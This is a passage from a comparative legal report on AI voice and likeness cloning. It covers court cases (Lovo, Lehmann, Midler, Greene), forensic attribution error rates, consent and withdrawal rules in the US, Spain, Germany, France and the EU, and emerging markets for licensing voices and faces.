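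Lovo's main argument against the Civil Rights Law claim was that the legislature, by adding a section on digital replicas of dead performers in 2021, must have meant to exclude replicas of living people. Oetken replied that New York's courts had already read "portrait" to include computer-generated images of living people, so the legislature had no need to add them. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. He thought copying by AI might be worse than older methods, since a clone made from a short recording is "capable of saying anything, forever". Lovo had sold the voices under invented names, but that did not help its defense.

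The statute gives people one year from first publication to sue, and Lovo had first published the voices well over a year before the actors sued. Oetken let the claim continue because a new publication restarts the year and Lovo's system kept generating new speech in the actors' voices.

The opinion gives less support to the property view than one might expect from a publicity case. Oetken quoted an older New York decision, under which the statute protects a person's identity and "not merely a property interest". When he rejected the trademark claim, he worried about what happens when people can sell rights in their identity. Jacques Cousteau had assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society before he died, and the Society later won a case barring his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business.

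The New York court has not decided whether Lovo violated the actors' rights, and it may never do so, although *Vocal Identity Under Siege by AI Voice Cloning Technologies* (Lee and Sun, 2026) reports that it found a violation. Lovo filed for bankruptcy in May 2026, and Oetken paused the case shortly before a hearing on another motion to dismiss. The company estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The actors had hoped to represent everyone whose voice Lovo had used, so even a complete victory might bring each person very little.

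### The German voice of Bruce Willis

Manfred Lehmann has dubbed Bruce Willis into German for decades. A YouTuber used an AI-generated voice that sounded like his in two videos that mocked the German government and promoted the YouTuber's online shop. Lehmann's lawyers sent the YouTuber a warning letter, and Lehmann then sued him for the lawyers' costs and a notional licence fee. The YouTuber replied that he had obtained a synthetic voice lawfully from a software provider and that the videos were satire.

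The regional court Landgericht Berlin II ruled for Lehmann in August 2025. It held that the general right of personality includes a right to one's own voice, and that an imitation can violate this right whether a human mimic or a computer produces it. In 1989 a Hamburg court had already stopped an advertisement that imitated the voice of the dead comedian Heinz Erhardt. The Berlin judges thought many viewers would recognise Lehmann's voice, as some had in their comments. They thought those viewers might also believe he had agreed to take part and shared the YouTuber's politics.

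The court rejected the satire defence because the videos were not about Lehmann. They used his voice to attract viewers and sell goods, and the YouTuber could have made the same political points in another voice. The court awarded Lehmann €4,000, or €2,000 per video, as the fee for permission to use his voice, plus the cost of the warning letter.

A German court used this measure, a notional fee, for Paul Dahlke's scooter photograph in 1956. It is an odd remedy for Lehmann if his injury is that people will think he holds political views he doesn't hold, since it would pay him for appearing to hold them. The court in the show-jumper's case rejected a notional fee for much the same reason. German courts have since dropped that objection and now let people claim the fee even if they would never have agreed to the use, because the user has benefited either way.

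### Recognition and soundalikes

Each court asked, in its own words, whether listeners would recognise the performer. This test helps claimants because they need not explain how the software works, and a company cannot avoid liability by renaming the product. But the test provides no rule for people who naturally sound alike.

Trademark law does not require intent to copy, so Oetken reasoned that allowing Lehrman's trademark claim would let him sue a new actor whose natural voice happened to sound like his. Oetken thought this would burden competition and free expression, which was one of his reasons for dismissing the claim.

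American courts ruled on human soundalikes long before AI. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. When she refused, it hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Midler sued, and the federal appeals court in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) held that California's publicity statute did not apply, because it covered the use of a person's actual voice and the commercial used someone else's. She won under judge-made law instead. The court limited its rule to cases where someone deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

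Tom Waits relied on that rule in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). He had publicly said that he disapproved of musicians doing commercials. Frito-Lay's agency hired a singer who could imitate him very well to advertise corn chips, and the jury had to decide whether people who knew Waits's voice would believe that he was singing. He won $375,000 in compensation for the use of his voice and $2 million in punitive damages. Although lawyers usually classify the case under publicity rights and property, the compensation included $200,000 for injury to his peace, happiness and feelings, twice the $100,000 awarded for the market value of his services.

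These limits protect people who naturally look or sound like someone else, because they are not deliberately imitating anyone. They also make intent important, which is why people paid so much attention to what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote about the ChatGPT voice called Sky. Sky resembled Scarlett Johansson, who had turned OpenAI down. The company attributed the voice to another actor and denied trying to copy Johansson, but she had played a chatbot in the film *Her*, and Altman posted the single word "her" around the time of the launch. Johansson never sued, though Lee and Sun note that she took the post as a sign that the resemblance was deliberate.

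If Johansson had sued in California, the invitation and the post would have given her a decent argument under *Midler*, though OpenAI could have replied that it chose the other actor before approaching her and used that actor's natural voice. A Chinese or German court would probably have focused less on intent and more on whether listeners thought the voice was Johansson's. That approach would help her, but it is harder on the other actor, who may want to license their own voice.

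A pending case may settle some of this. David Greene, a former host of NPR's *Morning Edition*, sued Google in January 2026 over the male voice in NotebookLM, which turns users' documents into podcast-style conversations. In his complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026), Greene accuses Google of "theft" and says the company used copies of his voice to develop the product. Google says the voice is based on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*.

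Greene also argues that even if Google is right about this, the technical means don't matter, because Google deliberately made the voice similar enough for ordinary listeners to take it for his (the federal court's *Greene v Google LLC et al REMAND order* (2026)). This applies *Midler*'s theory to software. In July, Judge Breyer sent the case back to the California courts because it concerned the voice users hear and not the training data, so copyright law did not displace it (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Google suffers another legal setback* (2026)). In October, a state judge rejected Google's argument that the complaint failed to state a valid claim (Coats's *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (2026)), but Greene still has to prove his case.

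In a proposed class action against Suno, an AI music service, musicians complain that users can type in an artist's name and get songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke the artist. A federal judge has let the case continue, according to The Tokyo Ticker's *Your voice is not a genre* (2026). If this looser kind of resemblance is enough, the right covers much more than a voice.

### Can software say whose voice it is?

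Greene's lawsuit reportedly cites a forensic analysis that found, with 53–60% confidence, that Google had trained the voice on his recordings, which is not much better than chance. Better software may not solve this, because the largest relevant experiment suggests that professional voices are especially hard to tell apart.

For *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, Kato (2026) collected about 63 hours of recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors, mostly from their agencies' websites. Speaker-recognition software, like cloning software, represents each voice as a set of numbers, and two recordings match if their numbers are close enough. Kato made a reference list of about 1,100 actors, cloned some of their voices with several programs, and checked which actor the recognition software named for each clone. He set the threshold for a match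 where false matches and missed matches were equally common on real recordings.

He also cloned the voices of 65 freelance actors who were not on the list. None of these clones should have matched anyone on the list, so every match was a false accusation. Finally, he generated 60 voices from written descriptions, with no real speaker as a model.

| Test | General English-trained software | Software trained on Japanese voice actors |
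|---|---|---|
| Clones of listed actors that the software could still match to the right person (two strongest cloning programs) | 51–68% | 68–82% |
| Clones of listed actors for which it named a different actor (all programs) | 12–19% | 1.5–10% |
| Clones of unlisted people for which it named a listed actor | 46–54% | 14–18% |
| Invented voices for which it named a listed actor | 17% | 12% |

A stricter threshold reduces false accusations but misses more clones. With the general software, Kato could cut false accusations for one cloning program from 19% to 0.3%, but the share of clones matched to the right actor then fell from 68% to 14%. At a similarly strict setting, the specialised software still matched 57%, with almost no false accusations.

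The errors come largely from the voices themselves. Trained actors sound more alike than members of the public, and each performs in many styles, so one actor's cartoon villain may sound closer to a colleague's villain than to his own narration. Real recordings of the unlisted actors triggered false matches about as often as their clones did. Synthetic speech also differs slightly from real speech, which can push a good clone's score below the threshold for a match.

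Even the lower error rates are a problem when many suspect clips come from people who are not on the list. Suppose a talent agency scans 1,000 cloned voices, of which 100 copy its actors and 900 copy other people. With the specialised software and the cloning program on which it did best, the agency would correctly match at most 82 of the 100. It would also falsely accuse someone in about 122 of the other 900 cases, at an error rate of 13.6%, so most of its accusations would be wrong.

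A lawsuit usually starts with a named claimant, so the software only has to compare two voices instead of searching a list of 1,100. This is easier, but Kato points out that real and synthetic speech still differ, and that a threshold that works well for one speaker may work poorly for another. The study is also limited as evidence about courts because no court uses this procedure, all the actors were Japanese, and some clones came from the same audio that Kato used to build the reference list, which probably made them easier to match.

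Human listeners may not do better. Kato cites an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues in which 798 regular viewers of an online performer judged whether pairs of acted voices came from the same person. When the pairs included the performer they followed, the viewers did somewhat better than chance, but 56% of them judged that a pair from two different people came from the same person. With unfamiliar voices they did worse than chance. The experiment used only one performer and one trial per condition, but it suggests that courts should be careful when a claimant's fans say they recognise his voice, and that whether listeners would recognise a voice depends on who the listeners are.

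The best evidence in the decided cases was about where the voice came from. In the Beijing case, the contracts showed that it came from Yin's recordings. Lovo told the actors' lawyers that it had created the voices Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman from the Fiverr recordings, so neither court needed software to identify the source. Greene has no such admission from Google. If Google has records of hiring and recording another actor, a judge can order it to produce them, and they should be more useful to a court than another similarity score.

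However, a company may be liable even if it proves that the voice came from someone else. Kato describes a company that properly licenses one actor's voice and is then sued by a second actor because the clone sounds like her. If the legal test is only whether people recognize her voice, the second actor may win even though nobody copied her. A fair rule would require both recognition and either copying or deliberate imitation. *Midler* comes close to this rule for famous singers, and the Beijing court had evidence of both resemblance and copying.

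### Who cannot use these rights

In 2024, after a Maryland high school principal declined to renew his athletic director's contract, the director cloned the principal's voice to fake a recording of him making racist remarks. The recording spread online and caused outrage. Lee and Sun report that FBI analysts later found traces of AI in it, and that the director took a plea deal and received a four-month sentence. The recording badly harmed the principal, but it was not used to advertise or sell anything. He would therefore have no claim for the use of his voice under a statute like New York's, which requires a use for advertising or trade. He would have to bring a different claim, such as defamation.

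More than thirty American states recognise a right of publicity, but according to Lee and Sun it tends to protect only identities with commercial value. They cite *Pesina v. Midway* (1996), in which a martial artist whose filmed movements were used in the game *Mortal Kombat* lost his claim. Commercial value depends on how famous the claimant already was, and is a separate requirement from commercial use by the defendant. A supermarket that cloned a cashier's voice for its advertisements would be using it commercially, but the cashier's claim might still fail because the voice had no commercial value beforehand.

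Lehrman and Sage are well known to people who hire voice actors but not to the general public. This did not matter under New York's statute, which has a commercial-use rule but no fame requirement. *Midler* requires a widely known voice, so they could have had difficulty winning under it if Lovo had imitated them without using their recordings.

Japan's publicity right also developed around fame, since its Supreme Court framed it in 2012 as protection for a persona's power to attract customers. It is unclear whether the right covers voices. Kato says no court has tested this, but The Tokyo Ticker says Japan has already recognised voices in a case about an anime actor and TikTok.

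Personality rights in China and Germany belong to everyone, and a claimant need only be recognisable. The principal could sue there, and so could a cashier whose colleagues know her voice. In practice, recognisability still favours famous people because more listeners know their voices. Courts would help ordinary claimants by asking whether people who know the claimant would recognise her, as the jury in *Waits* had to, rather than whether the public at large would. The Beijing court's reference to the relevant part of the public leaves room for this test.

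### The definitions in the American and Danish bills

The NO FAKES Act and the Danish bill would both cover the Maryland principal. They differ more in how they define a copy.

The American bill covers computer-generated replicas that are "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable", and the Danish bill covers realistic digital imitations. Neither covers human mimics, so Midler and Waits would have to rely on the older cases. Because both bills require realism, they also leave out a crude clone, even if everyone can tell whom it imitates. The realism requirement seems right where the harm is deception, but less so for a sexual or humiliating fake, which can hurt the person without fooling anyone.

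Soundalikes are the harder problem. "Readily identifiable" describes how listeners react, so the American definition, read literally, might cover Sky if enough people heard Johansson, even though the voice came from another actor. "Imitation" suggests that the maker was copying a particular person, which would give the other actor a better defence. The American phrase also doesn't specify who must be able to identify the voice. Lehrman's friends and colleagues could readily recognise him in the Kyle Snow voice, but presumably very few of Lovo's subscribers could. If a court required an average subscriber to recognise the voice, most working voice actors would have no protection, although they are among the people whose voices companies most want to clone.

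### How far the ground changed the results

The choice between dignity and property has mattered little for performers whose voices someone used to make money. Yin would have had a good claim in New York, since the companies sold her voice without her written consent, and Lehrman and Sage would have had one in Beijing or Berlin. Lehmann's prospects in New York are less certain, mainly because the statute there exempts matters of public interest, and the YouTuber would have argued that political satire qualifies. Whether it does is a question of free expression, which the choice between dignity and property does not settle.

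Whether a right rests on dignity or property does not predict how courts calculate the award either. Lehmann received a market fee under a right based on human dignity, and the Beijing court also looked at market values, while Waits got most of his compensation for hurt feelings and lost standing. Dignity shows most clearly in the Beijing apology, which the platform had to make even though it was not at fault and owed Yin no money. A New York court might treat a buyer like that platform more harshly, since Oetken thought Lovo's subscribers could themselves be liable for using the cloned voices.

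The pure property claim did worst. Lehrman and Sage sued Lovo for conversion, the civil claim for taking someone's property, such as a car. Oetken dismissed it because the Civil Rights Law already governed the use of a person's identity. He let them proceed with their claim under that law, which began as a privacy statute.

Whether the right is based on dignity or property matters much more to ordinary people like the principal and the cashier. Personality rights cover them because they are people, while many American publicity laws first require that a voice have commercial value or that someone have used it to sell something. Legislators can remove those requirements and still call the right property, as the NO FAKES Act would.

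## Giving, limiting and withdrawing consent

Yin, Lehrman and Sage agreed to make recordings but did not agree to have their voices cloned. The case is harder when a performer agrees to a clone and then dislikes what the company does with it.

If a person's likeness and voice are treated as property, she is bound by the contract she signs. If they are treated as a matter of dignity, she keeps some say after signing. Existing and proposed laws fall somewhere between. The NO FAKES Act would restrict what people can sign away, and some European laws let people withdraw consent but may require them to pay compensation.

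### Who can agree, and in what form

The committee's rewrite of the NO FAKES Act, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), would require living adults to sign replica licences themselves. The version that senators introduced in May also accepted the signature of an "authorized representative", an option the rewrite keeps only for children and the dead. The change addresses a criticism that Rothman's *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate* (2024) made of an earlier version. Rothman, a law professor, pointed out that young performers and student athletes may let an agent, manager or relative sign for them. That person could then license a performer's replica for ten years without the performer seeing the contract.

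The committee's text requires a living person's own signature on every licence of their replica. Read literally, this rule would also apply when a company passes its permission on, as the media company in the Beijing case did, so the company would seem to need the performer to sign the second licence too.

The bill does not define "signature". American law has recognised electronic signatures since 2000, and a click can be one if the person intends it as a signature. Rothman worried that social media companies might collect replica licences through their terms of service. Those licences might fail for other reasons, such as vagueness, but the committee's text does not rule out signing with a click.

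When the bill's ban on assignment during life appeared in the 2024 version, the law firm Reed Smith read it as protection against studios and record labels, which could otherwise use their bargaining power to demand a performer's rights forever. This practical reason for the ban holds whether one thinks of a voice as property or as part of the person.

Under the American bill, a licence for someone under 18 could last five years at most, would end when the child turned 18, and would need a court's approval. A parent or manager could sign it. Rothman thinks these safeguards are insufficient because children who are old enough should have to agree to the particular uses themselves.

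Spain may go further. The *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica de protección civil de los derechos al honor* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), a bill the government sent to parliament in July 2026, would replace the country's 1982 law on honour, privacy and image. It presumes that people over 16 are mature enough to consent for themselves. For a child who is not mature enough, a parent or guardian would have to consent in writing and tell the public prosecutor beforehand. The prosecutor would have eight days to object, and a judge would rule on any objection. A use that damages a child's dignity or reputation would be unlawful even if the child and the parents had agreed to it. A seventeen-year-old could therefore license her voice more easily in Spain than in the United States, but the company could rely less on her consent.

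Adults in Spain can give consent without signing anything. The current law, BOE's *Ley Orgánica 1/1982, de 5 de mayo* (1982), requires express consent, and the new bill would also accept "unequivocal" consent, which could presumably include conduct. New York is stricter and requires written consent. But according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*, the criminal provision of the state's privacy statute does not list voices, so someone who uses a voice without written consent risks a lawsuit but not prosecution under the statute.

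### Which uses the permission covers

A licence under the NO FAKES Act would have to contain a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses" of the replica. The bill does not define the phrase, and Rothman's main criticism is that it could mean very little. She asks whether "a series of short films" by one company would be specific enough. If so, the company could put the performer's replica in pornographic scenes. A licence for a chatbot might cover anything the chatbot generated.

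Rothman thinks even a licence for one kind of product may be too broad. She mentions a Ukrainian student at the University of Pennsylvania whose clone, made without her consent, advertised candy and praised Putin and Russia. Even if the student had licensed her replica for candy advertisements, she would have needed a say over the script. Rothman wants licences to name specific, known uses and performers to sign each licence themselves. She seems right that a performer who knows only the product knows little about what her replica will say.

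California and New York have already legislated on this, though only for contracts under which someone performs personal or professional services. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, a replica clause in such a contract is unenforceable if it meets three conditions:

1. It lets the company create and use a replica in place of work the performer would otherwise have done in person.
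2. It does not describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity.
3. The performer had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the terms set out clearly in something she signed or initialled, nor a union whose collective agreement deals with replicas.

A clause is unenforceable only if it meets all three conditions. The Joint Policy Committee (2024), which bargains with performers' unions on behalf of American advertisers, tells its members that contracts without a specific description would be unenforceable. This overstates the law, because a vague clause is still enforceable if a lawyer negotiated it properly, and an unenforceable clause doesn't invalidate the rest of the contract. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Contracts against public policy* (2024), a clause must be both vague and negotiated without representation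 to be unenforceable.

There is also an exception for uses that fit both the contract and the fundamental character of the original performance. So a film studio can probably repair a muffled line of dialogue without having described the repair in advance. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, had opposed the bill because it feared interference with ordinary post-production work. It became neutral after legislators changed the wording, according to the Joint Policy Committee.

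The New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025) sets nearly the same three conditions. Its sentence about lawyers is unclear and could be read to leave a clause in force if the performer separately signed clear terms, even if she had no lawyer. It also defines replicas more narrowly, covering only simulations that a layperson could not readily tell from the real person.

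If Lehrman's messages on Fiverr had included a sentence allowing "any use, including AI", New York's rule would probably now void it, assuming he had no lawyer or union representing him. The rule would not void the same sentence if an actor's lawyer had negotiated it and explained it to her. Both states protect performers who did not understand what they were signing, and hold the others to what they agreed. The NO FAKES Act would require licences to describe the intended uses even when the performer has a lawyer, although it exempts licences under union agreements that address replicas.

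European courts play a larger part in limiting consent, by interpreting it in light of its purpose. In 1985 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that someone who had let a school biology textbook print a nude photograph had not agreed to its appearance on television. The Spanish bill would put a similar approach into statute. Judges would have to consider why the person consented, in what context, how widely she expected the material to spread, and what she could reasonably expect. The bill's preamble gives the example of someone who posts a picture on a social network. She lets people with access to her page see it, but does not allow anyone to use it elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an actor who puts a demo recording online has presumably not agreed to have her voice cloned.

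This approach gives performers more protection when the contract is broad and they did not expect the use. But the company cannot be sure what it has bought until a judge has considered what the performer expected.

### How long it lasts

The NO FAKES Act would limit a licence granted by a living adult to ten years. A 25-year licence would be valid for ten years and then end, because the bill makes a licence valid "only to the extent" that it does not exceed the limit. The bill would not prevent the two sides from signing another licence.

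When the licence ends, the company must stop making new replicas, but it may keep using existing recordings if the licence allows it. Rothman objects that uses could therefore extend far beyond ten years. An advertisement made in the ninth year could still be running in the thirtieth. The rule is hard to avoid for films, because a studio can't practically remove a character from a finished film whenever a licence expires. It makes less sense for advertisements, which companies replace often. A performer can negotiate an end date for each advertisement, but she or her lawyer has to think to ask for one.

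Rothman also asks what an exclusive licence would stop the performer from doing. Suppose an actor gives one company the exclusive right to her replica and then appears in a film that uses visual effects to make her look younger. The bill does not cover ordinary acting, but an altered performance can count as a digital replica if the alteration changes its fundamental character. The committee's text leaves unclear whether the company with the exclusive licence would then have a claim against the film's producers, or even against her.

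The U.S. Senate bill, as printed in June, would do little about contracts already signed. Conduct covered by a licence or contract would create liability only if the parties signed it after the Act became law. An actor who signed a broad replica clause in 2024 could not use the Act to escape it. California's rule depends on the date of the new performance, so it can defeat an old clause if the company generates the performance in or after 2025.

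### Taking consent back

The NO FAKES Act contains no right to withdraw consent. A performer who regretted a valid licence would have to wait for it to expire, unless the contract let her leave early or the company had breached the contract seriously enough to justify ending it.

Spanish law gives people the most freedom to withdraw consent. A person can permit particular uses and revoke that consent at any time, but must compensate the other side for the damage, including damage to its "justified expectations". A court may have to set the amount. This has been the rule since 1982, and the new bill repeats it. The bill also declares the right over one's image inalienable and makes any general waiver void.

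Under German law, despite its association with dignity, consent to the use of one's picture generally binds the person who gave it. She can withdraw it only for an important reason, and the standard example is a real change of conviction. Lawyers compare this with the copyright rule that lets authors recall a work that no longer reflects their beliefs if they compensate the publisher.

In 2015, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled on the case of an employee who had agreed in writing to appear in a promotional film about his company, which showed him only as one of the staff. After leaving the job, he revoked his consent and sued. The court held that his consent had not lapsed when his employment ended, and that he needed to give a plausible reason for withdrawing it, which he had not done. A court might more readily accept a reason where a company keeps producing new statements in someone's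 voice, since each one is a new intrusion.

French courts derive the right over one's image from Article 9 of the Civil Code, which protects private life, but they let the parties settle much by contract. In 2008 the highest civil court upheld a model's agreement because it clearly stated the permission's duration, territory, media and excluded contexts. The Civil Code also forbids perpetual commitments and lets either side end an open-ended contract after giving notice. Someone who has agreed to a fixed term is generally bound until it ends. In practice this is not very different from the NO FAKES Act, although the French right is based on the person and the American one would be based on property.

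A separate rule comes from Article 7 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. It applies to voice recordings because they are information about an identifiable person. Where a company relies on someone's consent to process such information:

- the company must be able to prove that she consented;
- she can withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was;
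- her withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful;
- she owes no compensation under the regulation, and a penalty for withdrawing would suggest that her consent was never free.

Article 7 of the GDPR gives people what looks like the strongest right to withdraw consent anywhere, but it applies only when a company relies on consent to process personal data. Consent is one of six permitted grounds, and another is that the processing is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. A studio that has hired an actor to supply a voice for cloning will naturally rely on the contract, so Article 7 will not apply. The regulation has stricter rules for biometric data used to identify people, but they probably do not cover cloning, which uses a voice to imitate someone.

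The result is a little perverse, because a person who ticked a consent box in a free voice app can withdraw consent at no cost, while a professional who earns her living with her voice often cannot.

### The case for binding deals

Performers also have reason to want binding contracts, because companies pay more for them. The same concern lay behind *Haelan*, the chewing-gum case.

A free right of withdrawal might reduce the fee a performer can get for her voice. As a rough calculation, suppose her cloned voice is worth $10,000 a year to a publisher, which would therefore pay up to $100,000 for ten years, ignoring interest. If she can withdraw at the end of any year, and the publisher thinks there is a 10% chance each time that she will, it can expect about 6.5 years of use and will pay no more than about $65,000. It will pay even less if her withdrawal would force it to re-record a series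 of audiobooks halfway through.

Compensation solves most of this problem. If a narrator must cover the publisher's losses when she withdraws consent, the publisher can safely offer her the full price. However, a star can then afford to withdraw when an ordinary narrator cannot, which is awkward for a right that is supposed to belong equally to everyone.

The argument for binding deals is a good objection to a free right of withdrawal, but it addresses only part of Rothman's criticism, because she accepts licences and objects to vague ones. A contract can bind a narrator for ten years while limiting the publisher to using her voice for its crime novels. This gives the publisher the security it needs and makes clear to the narrator what she has agreed to.

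Buyers sometimes need broad consent. A video game studio may want to generate thousands of lines that nobody has written yet, so it cannot list them in a contract. It could agree to exclude certain subjects, or let the performer approve scripts above a certain length. Either would give her more control than a general description of the game, but cause some delay. Performers with little bargaining power may not get these terms unless the law requires them, and this is the best argument for a stricter rule than "reasonably specific".

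### An advertisement she detests

Suppose an actor signs a ten-year licence that lets a production company use her cloned voice in "audio advertisements for consumer products and services". She gets $100,000 in advance and no right to approve scripts. In the third year, the company makes an advertisement for a payday lender. She thinks payday loans ruin people and wants the advertisement withdrawn.

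If the NO FAKES Act had been in force when she signed, a court would first check the form of the licence, which is in writing, signed by her and no longer than ten years. A payday loan is a consumer service, so the advertisement falls within the licence's description of permitted uses. She has no claim unless the court finds that description too vague. The company can make more loan advertisements until the tenth year, and it can keep running the old ones afterwards if the licence sets no end date for them.

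She might persuade the court that "consumer products and services" describes almost nothing. The licence would then be invalid and the advertisement unauthorised, but she would still have to show that the company knew this or deliberately avoided finding out. A company that honestly trusted its contract could deny that it knew. The bill also spares companies other than online services if they remove the material promptly after learning of the problem. She might therefore get the advertisement taken down without receiving the bill's minimum award of $25,000 per work against such a company.

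The laws in California and New York would help her only if she had no suitable lawyer or union. They might not apply even then, because a bare licence to use a voice may not be a contract for services.

In Spain, she could argue that the advertisement went beyond her consent, because someone who agrees to consumer advertising reasonably expects to advertise cars and shampoo, not payday loans. If the judge agreed, she would owe nothing and could claim damages. If the judge thought payday loans were foreseeable, she could still withdraw her consent, but she would have to pay compensation. That might include $70,000 for the seven unused years and $20,000 to replace her voice in current advertisements, which together are nearly everything she earned. Withdrawing only from loan advertisements should cost much less, though the statute does not expressly provide for partial withdrawal.

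A German court would want an important reason. Disliking the client might not be enough, since she agreed to advertise things she had not chosen. Her case would be stronger if her views had changed since she signed, for example because she had begun working with a debt charity. In France, the wording of the contract would probably decide the matter.

| Law | Can she stop the loan advertisement? | Can she end the whole licence in year three? | What would ending it cost her? |
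|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES Act | Only if the licence does not cover it or is invalid | Only if the contract allows it or the company has seriously broken it | Whatever the contract provides |
| Spain | Yes, if it goes beyond her consent or if she withdraws | Yes | The company's losses, including justified expectations |
| Germany | If it goes beyond the purpose of her consent, or she has an important reason to withdraw | Only for an important reason | Possibly compensation |
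| France | If it falls outside the limits in the contract | Generally not, since the term is fixed | Damages if she breaks the contract |
| Article 7 of the EU data protection regulation | Yes if the company relies on her consent, no if it relies on the contract | The same | Nothing |

Spain is the only country in the table where she can be sure of her right to withdraw consent, but she may not be able to afford to use it. A sentence in the original contract excluding loans, gambling and politics would have protected her better than moving the dispute to another country.

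### Permission for each use

Some proposals would make such exclusions routine. A Puerto Rican bill from May 2026, Senado de Puerto Rico's *P. del S. 1274* (2026), would add to the island's existing image law specific consent requirements for the use of a person's image, voice and other recognisable attributes.

A more technical proposal comes from Sony's AI research company. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, argue that a single yes or no cannot express what artists want, because a model can put their work or voice to an unlimited number of uses. They would have software check permission each time a user asks for something:

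1. One program reads the user's request and picks out any person or work it refers to.
2. A second program looks these up in a registry where artists have recorded their conditions.
3. If the request meets every condition, the system generates the output, records the use and credits the artist, who can then receive payment.
4. If the request fails a condition, or the registry has no entry for the person or work, the system refuses and suggests a change.

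Artists could change or revoke their entries, or set them to expire. The paper's example is the singer Grimes, who has let people use her voice in their own songs. The system would refuse a request for Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" in Grimes's voice, because Grimes's permission covers only original material and the song is not in the registry. The actor with the payday lender could have listed loans as a forbidden subject, and the system would have refused to produce the advertisement.

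The design also reduces the losses caused by withdrawal, because a user who pays for one song at a time loses little when a singer leaves the registry. A publisher halfway through an audiobook series would lose a lot, so the design would suit casual users better than companies with long projects, which would still want a fixed term.

Hutiri and colleagues present a design and a worked example but do not test how often the software would judge requests correctly. They acknowledge that nobody has established how accurate such checks can be, and that users may try to trick the software. People would also have to decide who runs the registry and what happens when several rights holders disagree. Famous artists might collect most of the income because users already know to ask for them. Some artists want no involvement with AI, however precise the permissions are.

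The larger difficulty for voices is that the registry works only on services that choose to consult it. Some cloning services make no technical check for consent, and people can run cloning software on their own computers. A registry could help honest companies keep to a performer's terms, but someone who wants to clone her voice without permission can use other software.

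## Licensing markets for voices and faces

People who can refuse permission to use their voice or face can also charge for that permission. People ranging from film stars to those who have never acted now license their voices and faces to audiobook publishers, advertisers, game studios and makers of AI-generated dramas. Supporters of property-based rights often argue that ownership helps these sellers bargain for a fair price. Enough prices and contracts are public to test that argument, at least roughly.

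### What people sell and how they earn from it

A seller may give the buyer recordings or scans from which to build a replica, or a platform may build the replica, keep it on its own servers and charge customers for access. Access is easier to control than files, because the platform can count each use and block a customer who breaks the rules. A buyer who holds the files can pass them on, as the media company did with Yin's audiobooks.

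ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, lets voice actors license clones of their voices to its customers. An actor uploads about two hours of clean recordings and reads a short text within a time limit to show that the voice is hers. Once the company has trained the clone, she chooses the permitted uses, a price tier and a notice period of up to two years. If she withdraws the voice, customers can keep using it until the notice period ends. She earns money whenever a paying customer generates speech with the voice, but nothing from customers on free accounts. According to ElevenLabs' *Payouts*, her default rate is lower if she chooses a shorter notice period.

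Companies that sell video avatars more often pay a one-time flat fee. Their customers choose a face, a language and a tone, and type in a script. The person depicted receives up to a few thousand euros, depending on the length of the contract and how well known they are, according to The Star's *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025). The South Korean actor Simon Lee, who licensed his image this way, later found videos on TikTok and Instagram in which his likeness posed as a surgeon or a gynaecologist to promote dubious health cures. He told The Japan Times (2025) that his contract stopped him from getting them removed. A flat fee also gives the company little reason to tell him about new uses, since they cost it nothing extra.

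In China, demand comes largely from microdramas, serials made for phones. More than 95% of those released in the first three months of 2026 reportedly used AI in production, according to the Lowy Institute's *Losing face?*. Producers can browse catalogues of real people by age, gender or type of face, such as "rugged" (Tech Brew's *Now available to rent*). An ordinary person's face costs about 100 yuan ($15) for a single short video, though some platforms set a minimum of 500 yuan. Professional actors may ask several thousand, and a few listings reach 10,000, according to Li (2026), *Rent your face for AI dramas?*, which cites state television. These are asking prices, and a listing may attract no buyers.

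A few musicians prefer a share of the revenue. In 2023, Grimes offered to split royalties equally with anyone who made a successful song using her AI voice, according to Béchard in *Scientific American*.

Advertisers often want all the rights to a performer's likeness and voice for one price. Murphy (2026) explains in *Clone Wars*, a set of slides for a law firm's conference, that clients ask for the right to alter both in any medium, "in perpetuity throughout the universe", because they don't yet know what the advertisement will look like. A performer without a lawyer may not know that California and New York would not enforce some clauses this broad.

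### Who keeps the scans and who checks the use

Hollywood's talent agencies have started to act as custodians of their clients' likenesses. Creative Artists Agency (CAA) records its clients' faces, bodies, voices and movements for an archive called the CAAvault. The clients own the scans, according to Broadcast, and the AI company Veritone stores them. CAA's rival WME leaves both recording and storage to outside AI companies, TheWrap reports. Under either arrangement, a star can offer a studio a finished replica and negotiate its use, instead of letting the studio make one and keep it.

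Sellers still have to find out what buyers do with their replicas. YouTube's *Partnering with Creative Artists Agency* describes a programme, with CAA as its first partner, to test tools that help people find and manage AI copies of their likeness on the site. Such a tool can find a video of Simon Lee dressed as a surgeon, but someone still has to check whether the seller's contract allows each video it finds. A star's agent can do that, but a seller who earned $15 probably can't afford to hire someone.

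### The permissions in Sora

OpenAI's video app Sora, which became popular in autumn 2025, had a permission system for likenesses that involved no payment. Users could record their face and voice as a "character", originally called a cameo, and decide who could put it in videos. They could revoke access at any time, see every video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts, and delete any they disliked. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) also describes an optional setting that kept a character out of embarrassing situations. This is close to what a defender of dignity would want, because people kept control of their likenesses after agreeing to their use.

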